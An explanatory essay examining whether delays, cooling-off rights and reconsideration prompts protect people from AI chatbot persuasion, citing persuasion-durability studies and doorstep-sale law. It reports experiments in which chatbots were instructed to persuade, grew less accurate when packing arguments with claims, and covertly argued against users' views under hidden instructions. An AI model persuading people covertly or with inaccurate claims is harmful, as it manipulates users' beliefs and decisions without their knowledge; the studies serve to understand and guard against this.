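# Deliberative friction as a safeguard against AI influence on beliefs and preferences

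## What deliberative friction is and what it would have to do

Deliberative friction is a delay, prompt or required step between an influence and the decision that follows from it, meant to make a person reconsider before the decision takes effect. Consumer law has used such steps since the 1960s, mostly against high-pressure salespeople, and designers of apps and AI tools have since adopted them. They now have a new use in conversational AI, because chatbots change minds more effectively than professional canvassers, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

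Suppose Ruth asks a shopping chatbot why her tap water tastes chalky. Twenty minutes later she believes the water is unsafe, she wants a filter more than the weekend away she had been saving for, and she is about to sign a two-year rental contract at £40 a month. A rule against hasty sales could make her wait three days before signing, let her back out after signing, or void the contract unless she confirms it a week later. It could also require an "Are you sure?" message, or keep the "sign" button locked until she has typed out her reasons.

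### The forms of friction

| Form | When it acts | If Ruth does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting period**: a required delay before a person may act | Before she signs | Usually no contract, since she has to come back and sign |
| **Right to cancel** (or cooling-off period): a period in which a person may undo an agreement without giving a reason | After she signs | The contract stands |
| **Opt-in confirmation**: a rule under which an agreement lapses unless the person confirms it later | After she signs | The contract lapses |
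| **Reconsideration prompt**: a message that asks a person to think again but lets them continue at once | As she signs | The message stays on the screen, but one tap dismisses it and the sale goes through |
| **Cognitive forcing**: a design that requires a person to wait, commit to an answer or write a reason before going on | Before she sees the AI's advice, or before she can act on it | The advice or the button stays locked |

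People often do nothing, so the last column can decide the outcome. If Ruth does nothing, the contract stands under a right to cancel but ends under opt-in confirmation. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012) proposes switching doorstep sales from the first rule to the second, or from "presumed consent" to "presumed withdrawal". It compares this to German law on minors, where a contract generally depends on the consent of a legal representative. In a doorstep sale, the buyer's future self would be the representative. However, a buyer who was happy with the purchase but forgot to confirm it would lose it.

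Real rules often mix these forms. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) reproduces a list by the legal scholar Lauren Willis of things a sales interface could do: require a confirmation that nobody can give mindlessly, interrupt with a warning, hold the buyer on a screen long enough to read an explanation, set a short test of the important facts, or make the sale easy to reverse. The forms also overlap, since a confirmation step that takes one careless click is in effect a reconsideration prompt.

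### How designers came to want friction

For most of the history of software, designers treated delay as a defect. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that classic research on human-computer interaction made fast response a core principle of usability. The opposite idea, that slowing people down can help them, developed from efforts to break unwanted habits. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, trace it through "microboundaries", small obstacles that interrupt automatic behaviour, and through lockouts and delayed access in apps meant to curb scrolling. Designers of AI tools later borrowed it to reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong.

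The legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch reached a similar conclusion using the speed bump as their model. They point out that drivers slow down mainly because they expect discomfort and damage if they don't, rather than because of the physical drag on the tyres. The bump also slows ambulances, and they accept that any friction involves such trade-offs. In a later interview, Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann said that no one argues for speed bumps every five yards.

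The name "positive friction" owes much to Chen and Schmidt, who set out a classification in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). They draw two axes. One runs from friction that inhibits action to friction that stimulates it, and the other from pursuing a goal the person already has to opening up new possibilities. Crossing the axes gives four types:

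- **Self-control** ("saving me from myself") helps people resist what they already know they should not do. Chen and Schmidt's examples include the "Read before you post" prompt on X, formerly Twitter, and the notice under ChatGPT's input box telling users to check important information.
- **Questioning assumptions** interrupts behaviour on autopilot, as when a news recommender shows opposing views.
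- **Stimulating action** pushes people to do something, such as keeping their hands on the wheel while Tesla's Autosteer drives.
- **Deprioritizing efficiency** slows an activity so that people notice other kinds of value in it. One example is the requirement that academic authors explain what AI contributed to their research.

In Chen and Schmidt's framework, protection against influence falls mostly under self-control and questioning assumptions. The framework classifies designs but does not test them, though Chen and Schmidt openly discuss failures. Tesla drivers used weights, and sometimes oranges, to defeat the steering-wheel check. People kept believing references that ChatGPT had invented, despite a clearly visible notice.

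Later experiments have had more mixed results. Chen and Gero built six frictions into a chatbot and had 24 people use all of them in short writing tasks. In one, users had to draft their own answer before the model replied. In another, the reply stayed blurred unless they held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. All six raised workload, time and the writer's sense of owning the text, but their effects on memory were inconsistent, and the researchers concluded that added effort was not enough by itself. It helped when users spent it forming or interpreting the answer and got in the way when they spent it managing the interface. The study was about writing, so it is not direct evidence about persuasion, but it suggests that the amount of friction is not a useful measure of protection.

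Another difficulty is that users may reject friction. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI for ideas, one participant who had copied the AI's output word for word in the frictionless condition rejected friction outright. The paper infers that the users who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. The evidence is thin, but if the inference is right, voluntary friction will tend to miss the people who need it most.

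### Four ways a pause might help

Why would a delay or a prompt change Ruth's decision at all? There are at least four plausible answers, and they predict different things.

She may be frightened, and fear subsides with time. Chen and Schmidt distinguish a "hot state," in which people act on impulse, from a "cold state," in which they know better. Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), applies a similar idea to contracts. Surprise, time pressure and the awkwardness of ending a sales conversation can distort what a buyer wants, and a right to withdraw makes sense if the distortion normally corrects itself within the withdrawal period. On this account, a delay should work without any prompt or new fact, and a few days should do nearly as much as a month. The benefit should be large for heated decisions and close to nothing for someone a chatbot has calmly persuaded with a page of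 statistics.

Another possibility is that Ruth's first judgement was quick and careless, and reasoning would correct it. Design papers usually describe this using the terms "System 1", for fast, intuitive thinking, and "System 2", for slow, analytical thinking. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) is typical in treating friction as a way to move people from the first to the second. If that is how friction works, asking Ruth for her reasons should help immediately, and simply making her wait should do little. Asking for reasons should fail, however, if she reasoned carefully the first time, or if she knows too little about water chemistry to find the flaw in what the chatbot told her.

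Another possibility is that the influence fades. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, describes the theory behind American cooling-off laws as the hope that consumers, given time to reflect, will "shake off" the sales talk. But influence can also fade without reflection. Ruth may forget the argument and drift back to what she thought before. Her fear might be gone by morning while her belief about the water lasts for weeks, so this account predicts that longer waits will work better than shorter ones, and that calm arguments will wear off too, not only alarming ones. A survey some weeks later should find a smaller change in her belief even if nobody has asked her to think about it. The weakness is that the persuader can respond to the wait. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* argues that a cooling-off period gives sellers a reason to secure compliance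 that outlasts it. A chatbot with Ruth's phone number could also message her again on the second day.

Finally, she may learn something. She could have the water tested, or find the same filter at half the price. *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (Posner and Ben-Shahar, 2010) models the right as a trade-off between letting buyers learn about goods and protecting sellers from the depreciation of returned goods. Whether buyers learn anything depends on the product. Eidenmüller uses a standard distinction from economics: buyers can judge fruit by looking at it and a restaurant dinner by eating it, but they often cannot judge a lawyer's or doctor's services even afterwards. A right to withdraw is pointless for fruit and of little use for legal services, so it mainly helps buyers of goods whose quality becomes clear with use. Many of the claims a chatbot might make about health or politics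 are more like the lawyer's services, since a week of ordinary life will not show whether they are true. If a delay protects people by letting them get new information, it should help only when the information reaches them before the deadline, and giving it to them immediately should work about as well without any delay.

A waiting period allows all of these to happen at once, so a fall in purchases does not show why people changed their behavior. They may not even have had second thoughts, because some people will give up merely because coming back is a nuisance. That would deter sensible purchases about as readily as foolish ones. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test conditions such as a prompt without a delay, a delay without a prompt, or new information with neither.

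### Beliefs, preferences and actions

The chatbot gave Ruth a belief (the water is unsafe), a preference (a filter over a weekend away) and a readiness to act (signing the contract). These tend to change together, but one can change without the others. She might learn that the water is fine and still want the filter. Or she might still believe the water is unsafe but let the contract lapse because her rent is due. Researchers measure a *belief shift* by comparing what people say they believe before and after a conversation. *Compliance* means doing or choosing what the AI steered the person towards, whatever the person says they believe.

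The best evidence that the two need separate treatment comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI models talk with UK adults about real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people, and recorded both attitudes and actual signatures. Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

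With so few conditions, the study could easily miss a moderate correlation, and these figures compare versions of a chatbot, so they do not show that belief and action are unrelated within one person. Two details are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions can change separately. Instructing the model to pack the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight at producing signatures. Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The actions required little of people, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that more demanding behaviour may follow a different pattern.

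This affects which safeguard to use. A prompt to check the facts might help someone whom the AI has misinformed, but a supporter whom the AI has merely nudged into signing has no false claim to find. A waiting period can delay an action, such as signing or paying, but it can't delay the forming of a belief. Ruth's three-day wait could save her £960, but she might still believe that the water is poisonous and tell her neighbours so.

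### Selective protection

Some of what chatbots tell people is true and useful, so a safeguard should be judged by which kinds of influence it blocks as well as how much. *Selective protection* means reducing misleading or unwanted influence more than accurate or welcome influence.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 believe a true claim and 50 believe a false one. A chatbot argues for each claim, and belief in each rises to 70. If a pause halves the effect of every argument, both figures rise only to 60. Fewer people believe the false claim than without the pause, so testing only that claim would make the pause look successful. But fewer people believe the true claim too, so the pause has made the group harder to persuade without making it better at telling the two claims apart.

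The result is worse if the true argument was already the stronger one. If the true argument raises belief from 50 to 80 and the false one raises it from 50 to 60, halving both effects gives 65 and 55, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 10. A selective safeguard would give something like 78 and 52. Weakening both arguments equally might still be worthwhile as a precaution where a false belief leads to irreversible harm and a true one brings only a modest benefit, but it would not improve anyone's judgement.

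Misinformation researchers call this gap discernment. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used it in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* to test a briefing on common persuasion tactics. The briefing trained participants without delaying them, but the measure applies equally to friction. In one test, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing survey respondents, rated how believable various claims were on a seven-point scale. The briefing alone lowered its ratings of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its ratings of false ones, so the gap halved from 0.88 to 0.44. When the researchers added a reminder that persuasive technique does not make a claim false, the gap rose to 1.96.

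People gained less. Among 749 US adults, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance, and by 0.42 points on claims about topics they found unfamiliar. Their belief in true claims held steady, which is one of the two things selective protection requires. Guo and colleagues could show this only because they had included true claims.

No fact settles whether Ruth should prefer a filter to a weekend away, so a preference has to be compared with a *reflective preference*, one she would keep after informed and unpressured reflection. Senator Frank Moss used roughly this standard in 1971 when he told the Federal Trade Commission, in testimony that Sovern quotes, that under a cooling-off rule buying would have to make as much sense "after mature reflection" as it did during the sales pitch.

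## How long a chatbot's influence lasts

A waiting period might protect people simply because a chatbot's influence fades. Researchers can test this by surveying people again some time after a persuasive conversation and comparing them with a control group. On political questions, more than half of the average shift disappears within a month. But the main studies have no measurements from the first few days, when waiting periods usually run.

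### After one month

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consists of three experiments with UK adults. Its lead researcher later ran the petition experiments described above. The study included 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, participants rated a political proposal on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated the proposal again. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and the proposals covered 707 issues. The model was told to persuade participants in the treatment group, while it chatted with the control group about harmless topics such as dogs or office work. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

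The researchers surveyed people again a month after the first experiment. Their estimate covers only those who talked with GPT-4o and answered both surveys, so it doesn't measure how views changed among people who did not return. In conversations about ten selected issues, GPT-4o's effect on attitudes fell from 8.8 points on the day to 3.2 points a month later, so 36 percent of it remained. In conversations about a wider set of issues, the effect fell from 9.0 points to 3.8, with 42 percent remaining.

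Another group in the same experiment only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. Their attitudes moved by 6.1 points that day, less than in the conversation group. A month later, half of that effect remained, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured almost the same effect from the message (3.0 points) as from the conversation (3.2 points).

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure by a different method in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. More than 2,300 Americans took part, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Voters who talked with a chatbot arguing for the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by roughly two to four points on average.

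Lin and colleagues surveyed the participants again more than a month later, and 16 percent did not respond. Among those who did, about 34 percent of the initial shift in views remained. If everyone who did not respond had fully returned to their original view, the figure would be 25 percent.

This method follows changes within individuals, so it does not rest directly on the random assignment of people to chatbots. Lin and colleagues argue that little else could have moved someone's rating in the eight minutes between the first two measurements. When they compared the two randomly assigned groups directly, 26 percent of the original effect remained, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. The voting questions show how imprecise the follow-up was. The effect on intentions to vote for Harris was about three points both on the day and a month later, while the effect on intentions to vote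 for Trump fell from about two points to nothing. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) treat the third of the effect that remained as an answer to critics who expected the shifts to be volatile, but the direct comparison supports that answer only weakly.

An older follow-up found no fading. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still just as low two months later. The subject may explain the difference. That chatbot offered evidence against one specific claim, whereas people keep hearing arguments from all sides about taxes or a presidential candidate. If corrections of false beliefs generally last longer than political persuasion, the passage of time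 would protect people somewhat from the persuasion while preserving more of the corrections. But the studies also differ in their participants, questions and chatbots, so comparing them can't establish that corrections last longer.

In the political studies, all participants received a disclosure and a reason to think again before the month leading up to the follow-up began. After the second rating, Hackenburg and colleagues showed participants their two scores and asked them to explain any difference. In a debriefing, they then told participants that the model was designed to persuade, and encouraged anyone whose views had changed to think about how and why. Lin and colleagues told their participants not to treat the chatbot's messages as impartial advice, and pointed them to election websites and fact-checkers. Ruth would get neither a disclosure nor a reason to think again from a shopping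 chatbot. If the debriefings caused some of the fading, influence will last longer outside a study than these figures suggest.

### Three days and two weeks

Three-day and 14-day cancellation rules run out well before any of these surveys took place, so the effect at those points has to come from a calculation. Suppose that 40 percent of a belief shift remains after 30 days, and that the decay is exponential, meaning that the shift loses the same fraction of what is left every day. The share remaining after *t* days is then

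R(t) = 0.4^(t/30)

At this rate, about 91 percent of the shift (0.4^0.1) would remain after three days and about 65 percent after 14 days. If the chatbot had made Ruth 20 points more confident that her water was unsafe, she would still be 18 points more confident after three days and 13 points more after two weeks. Half of the shift would be gone after about 23 days. On these assumptions, a three-day wait would do very little by itself to reduce the chatbot's influence.

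However, a single follow-up measurement cannot show how the effect faded over time. If 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, it could have declined steadily, or dropped overnight and then stayed the same for four weeks. Assuming the effect never grew, the figure establishes only that at least 40 percent remained at earlier points, such as day three and day 14.

A much later measurement, from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, rules out the simplest curve. The paper is also a good guide to how strong AI persuasion has become. Its first three experiments compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people at changing attitudes to UK policies. The AI models moved attitudes by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers, in the third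 experiment, by 6.9. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with someone from one of the human groups.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Roughly 69 percent of the participants in the three attitude experiments (2,782 people) answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but people who had talked with AI were no more or less likely to respond than people who had talked with humans.

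The exponential curve predicts that only 1 percent remains after five months, and about a hundredth of 1 percent after ten. Even the low end of the study's margin of error is about 3 percent. Influence therefore seems to fade more slowly as time goes on, although this conclusion comes from combining two studies that used different models and issues. The table compares the exponential curve with two others that also pass through 40 percent at 30 days.

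| Assumed curve | Left after 3 days | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: the same fraction goes every day | 91% | 65% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Partly permanent: 14% never fades and the rest decays exponentially | 90% | 63% | 40% | 14% |
| Power law: fast at first, then ever slower, R(t) = (1 + t)^−0.267 | 69% | 49% | 40% | 22% |

The partly permanent curve and the power law both fall within the later study's margin of error, about 3 to 26 percent, but they differ by 21 percentage points on day three. Researchers would need to survey people several times in the first two weeks to choose between them.

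The nearest evidence comes from about three weeks after a conversation. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some people a chatbot instructed to present social media favourably. About 60 percent of its effect remained three weeks later, but the margin of error is wide enough to fit every curve in the table. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days.

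Even a precise curve of the average shift would not show how individuals changed. If 40 percent of the average shift remains, everyone may have kept 40 percent of their own shift, or four people in ten may have kept all of it while the rest went back to where they started. This matters for a contract, which a person either signs or doesn't. A delay might stop most people from signing if everyone's belief weakens, but if four in ten keep the whole shift, those people will be as ready to sign after the delay as before it.

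### What people do before the influence fades

Even if a chatbot's influence fades, the actions people have already taken are not undone. In the fourth experiment in the comparison with expert humans, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a chatbot about something unrelated. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity over several years.

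About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. This shows that influence can be strong enough to get people to donate and still have no measurable effect a few months later, though the result might not hold for larger sums.

A delay before payment could have helped people who would have regretted giving, if the influence faded before the delay ended. It might also have reduced donations to a children's charity from people who were glad to give. The experiment had no delay, so it can't show how many participants were in each group.

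### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what made some conversations more persuasive than others by telling the models to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to moral values and listening closely before arguing. The most effective strategy was supplying facts and evidence, which moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

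The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effect.

Fact-checking rated 81 percent of those claims as accurate across all the models, but accuracy tended to fall in the most persuasive conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when instructed to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. In the conditions with the greatest predicted effect, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained fewer than six claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

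The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model made to produce many facts gets more of them wrong.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the comparison with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

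This kind of influence is hard to counter with a pause. Ruth might spend three days calmly believing six false statements about her water, because nothing about them feels wrong. A delay would give her time to check them, but she would have to go through 22 claims to find the six. Experiments on second thoughts can more directly test the separate question of whether thinking for longer weakens factual persuasion. The follow-up figures above are averages over accurate and inaccurate conversations, so they don't show whether people lose false beliefs sooner than true ones.

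The comparison with expert humans also tested a restriction on the chatbot instead of the listener. The researchers limited some of the AI models to messages of about 50 words and made them take about 90 seconds over each reply, as the debaters had done. The models' checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and their effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching.

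The researchers changed length and speed together, so the result does not show whether the extra time helped people resist. Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information explains the result, because scores for how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell about twice as far as scores for enjoyment and feeling understood. Such a limit would probably not reduce the influence of inaccurate claims more than that of accurate ones, since the two were about equally associated with persuasion.

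### Influence with no moment for a pause

The conversations described so far each had an end, so a pause could follow. A company could also influence its users gradually, by having a chatbot slip arguments into ordinary conversations over several weeks. There would be no signature or payment to delay, and users might not know that anyone was trying to persuade them.

Velez and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a chatbot platform built for the study. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject would fit naturally. The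 other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

The researchers chose basic income, a topic that should have made persuasion easy because few Americans hold firm views on it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Still, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across the topic. The researchers then added an economics news story and conversation suggestions to everyone's home screen, which brought the figure to 60 percent by the end.

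Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), with a margin of error from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign that one was building up.

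Rare exposure explains only part of the gap. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received the covert argument, their estimate of its effect doubled to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in open conversations.

The effect may also have faded over time. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. Decay would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the groups, because users' own behaviour determined which group they fell into.

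The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which favors it in the comparison. If 40 percent of the effect remained after a month, as in the earlier follow-ups, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the covert effect. If 14 percent remained after ten months, it would be about 0.05, not much larger than the covert effect at the end of the eight weeks. A company that kept up its covert campaign might therefore give up less influence by being subtle than the tenfold difference suggests, although the borrowed decay rates make this a rough estimate.

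Other features of the study could have made the influence look stronger or weaker than it would be elsewhere. Views on a more divisive subject would probably be harder to shift, and people outside a study would not be paid to keep talking. But the hidden instructions were deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

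A reconsideration prompt would be poorly suited to this kind of influence. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, so if a prompt appeared after every conversation, about 28 would be unnecessary for each one that followed an argument. Showing the prompt only after an argument would require someone to detect the argument, and a company that had hidden its instructions would have no reason to help.

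People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that this would discourage companies from trying harder to persuade users, but they also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. As a safeguard, they propose that independent auditors send chatbots the same questions over time and look for a political change in the answers, which would not require users to notice anything.

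## The right to cancel a doorstep sale

Unlike covert persuasion, a doorstep sale involves a signature, so the law can intervene at a specific moment. For about sixty years, the usual remedy for pressure selling has been a right to cancel. Studies suggest that few buyers use it, though the reason is less clear.

### What lawmakers expected reflection to undo

The rule began in Britain with credit sales. In 1962 the Molony Committee, a government review of consumer protection, suggested a cooling-off period for hire purchase (buying goods in instalments). It described the people it wanted to protect as "usually ignorant and credulous" and the other party as "lacking in scruple", but admitted that letting one side cancel a finished bargain was "novel and not inherently attractive". Parliament created the right in the Hire Purchase Act 1964. According to Sovern, Michigan passed its own version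 in 1965 and other US states soon followed, many with door-to-door sellers in mind.

In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before a borrower pledged a home as security, which would have worked as a waiting period. When House and Senate negotiators merged their bills, they replaced this requirement with a right to cancel within three business days after signing. They gave no reason for the change in their report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held hearings on doorstep selling in 1971, issued a rule with the same three-day right in October 1972, and put it into force in 1974.

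Witnesses at the hearings described several kinds of influence that they expected reflection to undo. One was politeness, since people find it embarrassing to ask a visitor to leave. As one law student put it, a buyer who walks out of the back door will find that "the salesman is still in his living room". Witnesses also blamed impulse and the difficulty, before the internet, of comparing prices at home.

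Some sellers deceived people. In a script that a senator entered into the record in 1968, the salesman offers a 20-volume reference library free in return for a testimonial letter. He says the family will pay only for yearbooks and a research service, at 9 cents a day for ten years, which he then changes to 45 cents a day for two years. Either way, the total is about $330. A buyer could work this out after the salesman left. But a few days of reflection will not expose a false claim about how long a vacuum cleaner lasts, especially if the seller holds back delivery until the right to cancel has expired.

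Nobody had much basis for choosing three days. Byron Sher, a law professor who studied the early proposals, thought a long period was probably unnecessary because "decompression" would normally set in soon after the salesman left. That is plausible for embarrassment or excitement, but less so for a belief. If the effect of sales talk fades at the same rate as that of the political persuasion described earlier, roughly 70 to 90 percent of the shift in belief would remain on the third day, depending on the shape of the decay.

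### How often buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that seemed to fall under these rules. Only 200 (10.7 percent) agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said that they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Together the 155 had given out at least 162,546 notices. Thirty-five percent said that no buyer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent reported that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled. By comparison, American shops took back goods worth 8.77 percent of their sales in 2012. That figure includes unwanted gifts and fraudulent returns, however, and shoppers have usually had a chance to try what they return.

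Sovern's percentages count sellers, not sales, so a builder with a few dozen customers counts as much as a gym with thousands. A small firm can easily have no cancellations by chance. If 1 percent of all buyers cancelled, a firm with 50 contracts would still have a 61 percent chance of having none. Sovern also surveyed 175 home improvement contractors and 25 gyms instead of pure door-to-door sellers, who had become too rare to survey. He suspects that firms willing to help a researcher without pay are less likely to bully their customers.

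Earlier studies using other methods reached similar results. A *Yale Law Journal* study of Connecticut's one-day cancellation right in 1969 found only seven dealers whose customers had used it. About 90 percent of the dealers who answered said they had let customers cancel before the law required it. In 1981 the research firm Walker interviewed 112 executives of direct-selling companies for the FTC. The executives estimated that buyers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days. Only 2 percent of the executives thought the rule had increased cancellations.

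A second study for the FTC in 1981 questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something at home, at a sales party or at work. None had used the right to cancel. Ignorance can't be the main reason, since 80 percent of the buyers said the seller had told them about the right before they agreed to buy. Only 28 buyers were less than very satisfied. But about 82 percent received the goods after the three days had run out, so most buyers couldn't have been disappointed with them in time to cancel. When dissatisfied buyers explained why they had done nothing, 27 percent said they had not wanted to offend the salesperson. This group is tiny, but lawmakers had hoped that a few days away from the salesperson would overcome this same politeness.

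The highest figure comes from Australia. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), which draws on 1,500 telephone interviews, found that about 8 percent of the state's consumers had used a right to cancel in the previous two years. This doesn't contradict the American figures, because it counts people instead of contracts and the rights in Victoria also covered houses, used cars and telephone sales. Someone who signed eight such contracts in two years, with a 1 percent chance of cancelling each, would have about an 8 percent chance of cancelling at least one.

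In the Victorian research, people who cancelled often did so either just after signing or just before the deadline. People rarely cancelled contracts for retirement homes or building work, because the negotiations had taken so long that anyone with doubts had already dropped out. Consumer Affairs Victoria concludes that a right to cancel helps most where little time passes between the first approach and the signature.

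How buyers learn of the right seems to matter too. Among the sellers in Sovern's survey who gave only written notice, 53 percent said that no buyer ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also told buyers aloud. Many people don't read contracts, and hearing about the right from the seller may make backing out feel acceptable. However, the sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One seller who didn't mention it explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Even among the sellers who told buyers aloud, 57 percent reported that fewer than 1 percent of their buyers cancelled.

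More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little, although Amway's general counsel had told senators in the 1960s to expect the "total destruction of our industry". When the FTC invited comments on its rule in 2009, the only merchant who objected was a seafood seller, who pointed out that customers could cancel and keep the fish. But hardly anyone uses the right, so it was bound to cost sellers little, and the low cost is weak evidence that the rule is a good bargain.

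### Why people stay in a deal

Suppose Ruth signs for her water filter on Friday and has doubts by Sunday. To cancel, she has to find the form and write to the company, while keeping the contract takes no effort. People tend to leave things as they are, which economists call inertia or status quo bias.

Owning something also makes people want to keep it. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a swap. Eighty-nine percent of the mug owners kept the mug, and 90 percent of the others kept the chocolate. People's tastes can't explain this, because the items were assigned at random. In another study, just holding a coupon for a restaurant made people like that restaurant more. A signed contract may have the same effect, making Ruth feel that cancelling means giving up the filter, even though it hasn't arrived yet.

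People also like to be consistent. Gamblers at racetracks grow more confident in a horse once they have bet on it, although nothing about the horse has changed. If Ruth cancels, she has to admit to herself that the salesperson fooled her or that she was careless, and it is more comfortable to remember her reasons for buying. The days after the sale then give her time to talk herself into the purchase, which is the reverse of what lawmakers expected. The same might happen to someone given the chance to reverse a choice that a chatbot steered.

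None of these forces stops every buyer from cancelling. Sovern notes that if buyers would never cancel, it should make no difference whether the seller mentions the right aloud. The forces are also hard to tell apart, since a buyer who keeps a contract out of laziness looks the same as one who has grown fond of the purchase or one who wanted it all along.

Salespeople can use the right to cancel as a selling point, because a hesitant buyer is easier to persuade if she believes she can change her mind. Gerard Brody, then head of the Consumer Action Law Centre, an Australian advocacy group, says in the centre's *Cooling off doesn't work* that sales staff use the right as "false reassurance", knowing that very few people will act on it. Paul Harrison, a marketing researcher at Deakin University, told The New Daily (2016) that this is a conscious tactic and part of sales training, because "getting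 the person to sign on the night is the critical thing".

Brody's evidence came from legal casework, which consists of sales that went wrong, so it can't show how common the tactic is. When Sovern asked American sellers whether buyers were more willing to buy because they could cancel, 31 percent said yes and 58 percent said no. Reassurance can also help a cautious person try something good. It does harm when buyers overestimate how likely they are to cancel, and Sovern cites research in which people expected to opt out later and then found that they had no time. First Alliance, a lender accused of predatory practices, defended itself in the press by saying that a borrower had had two opportunities to cancel.

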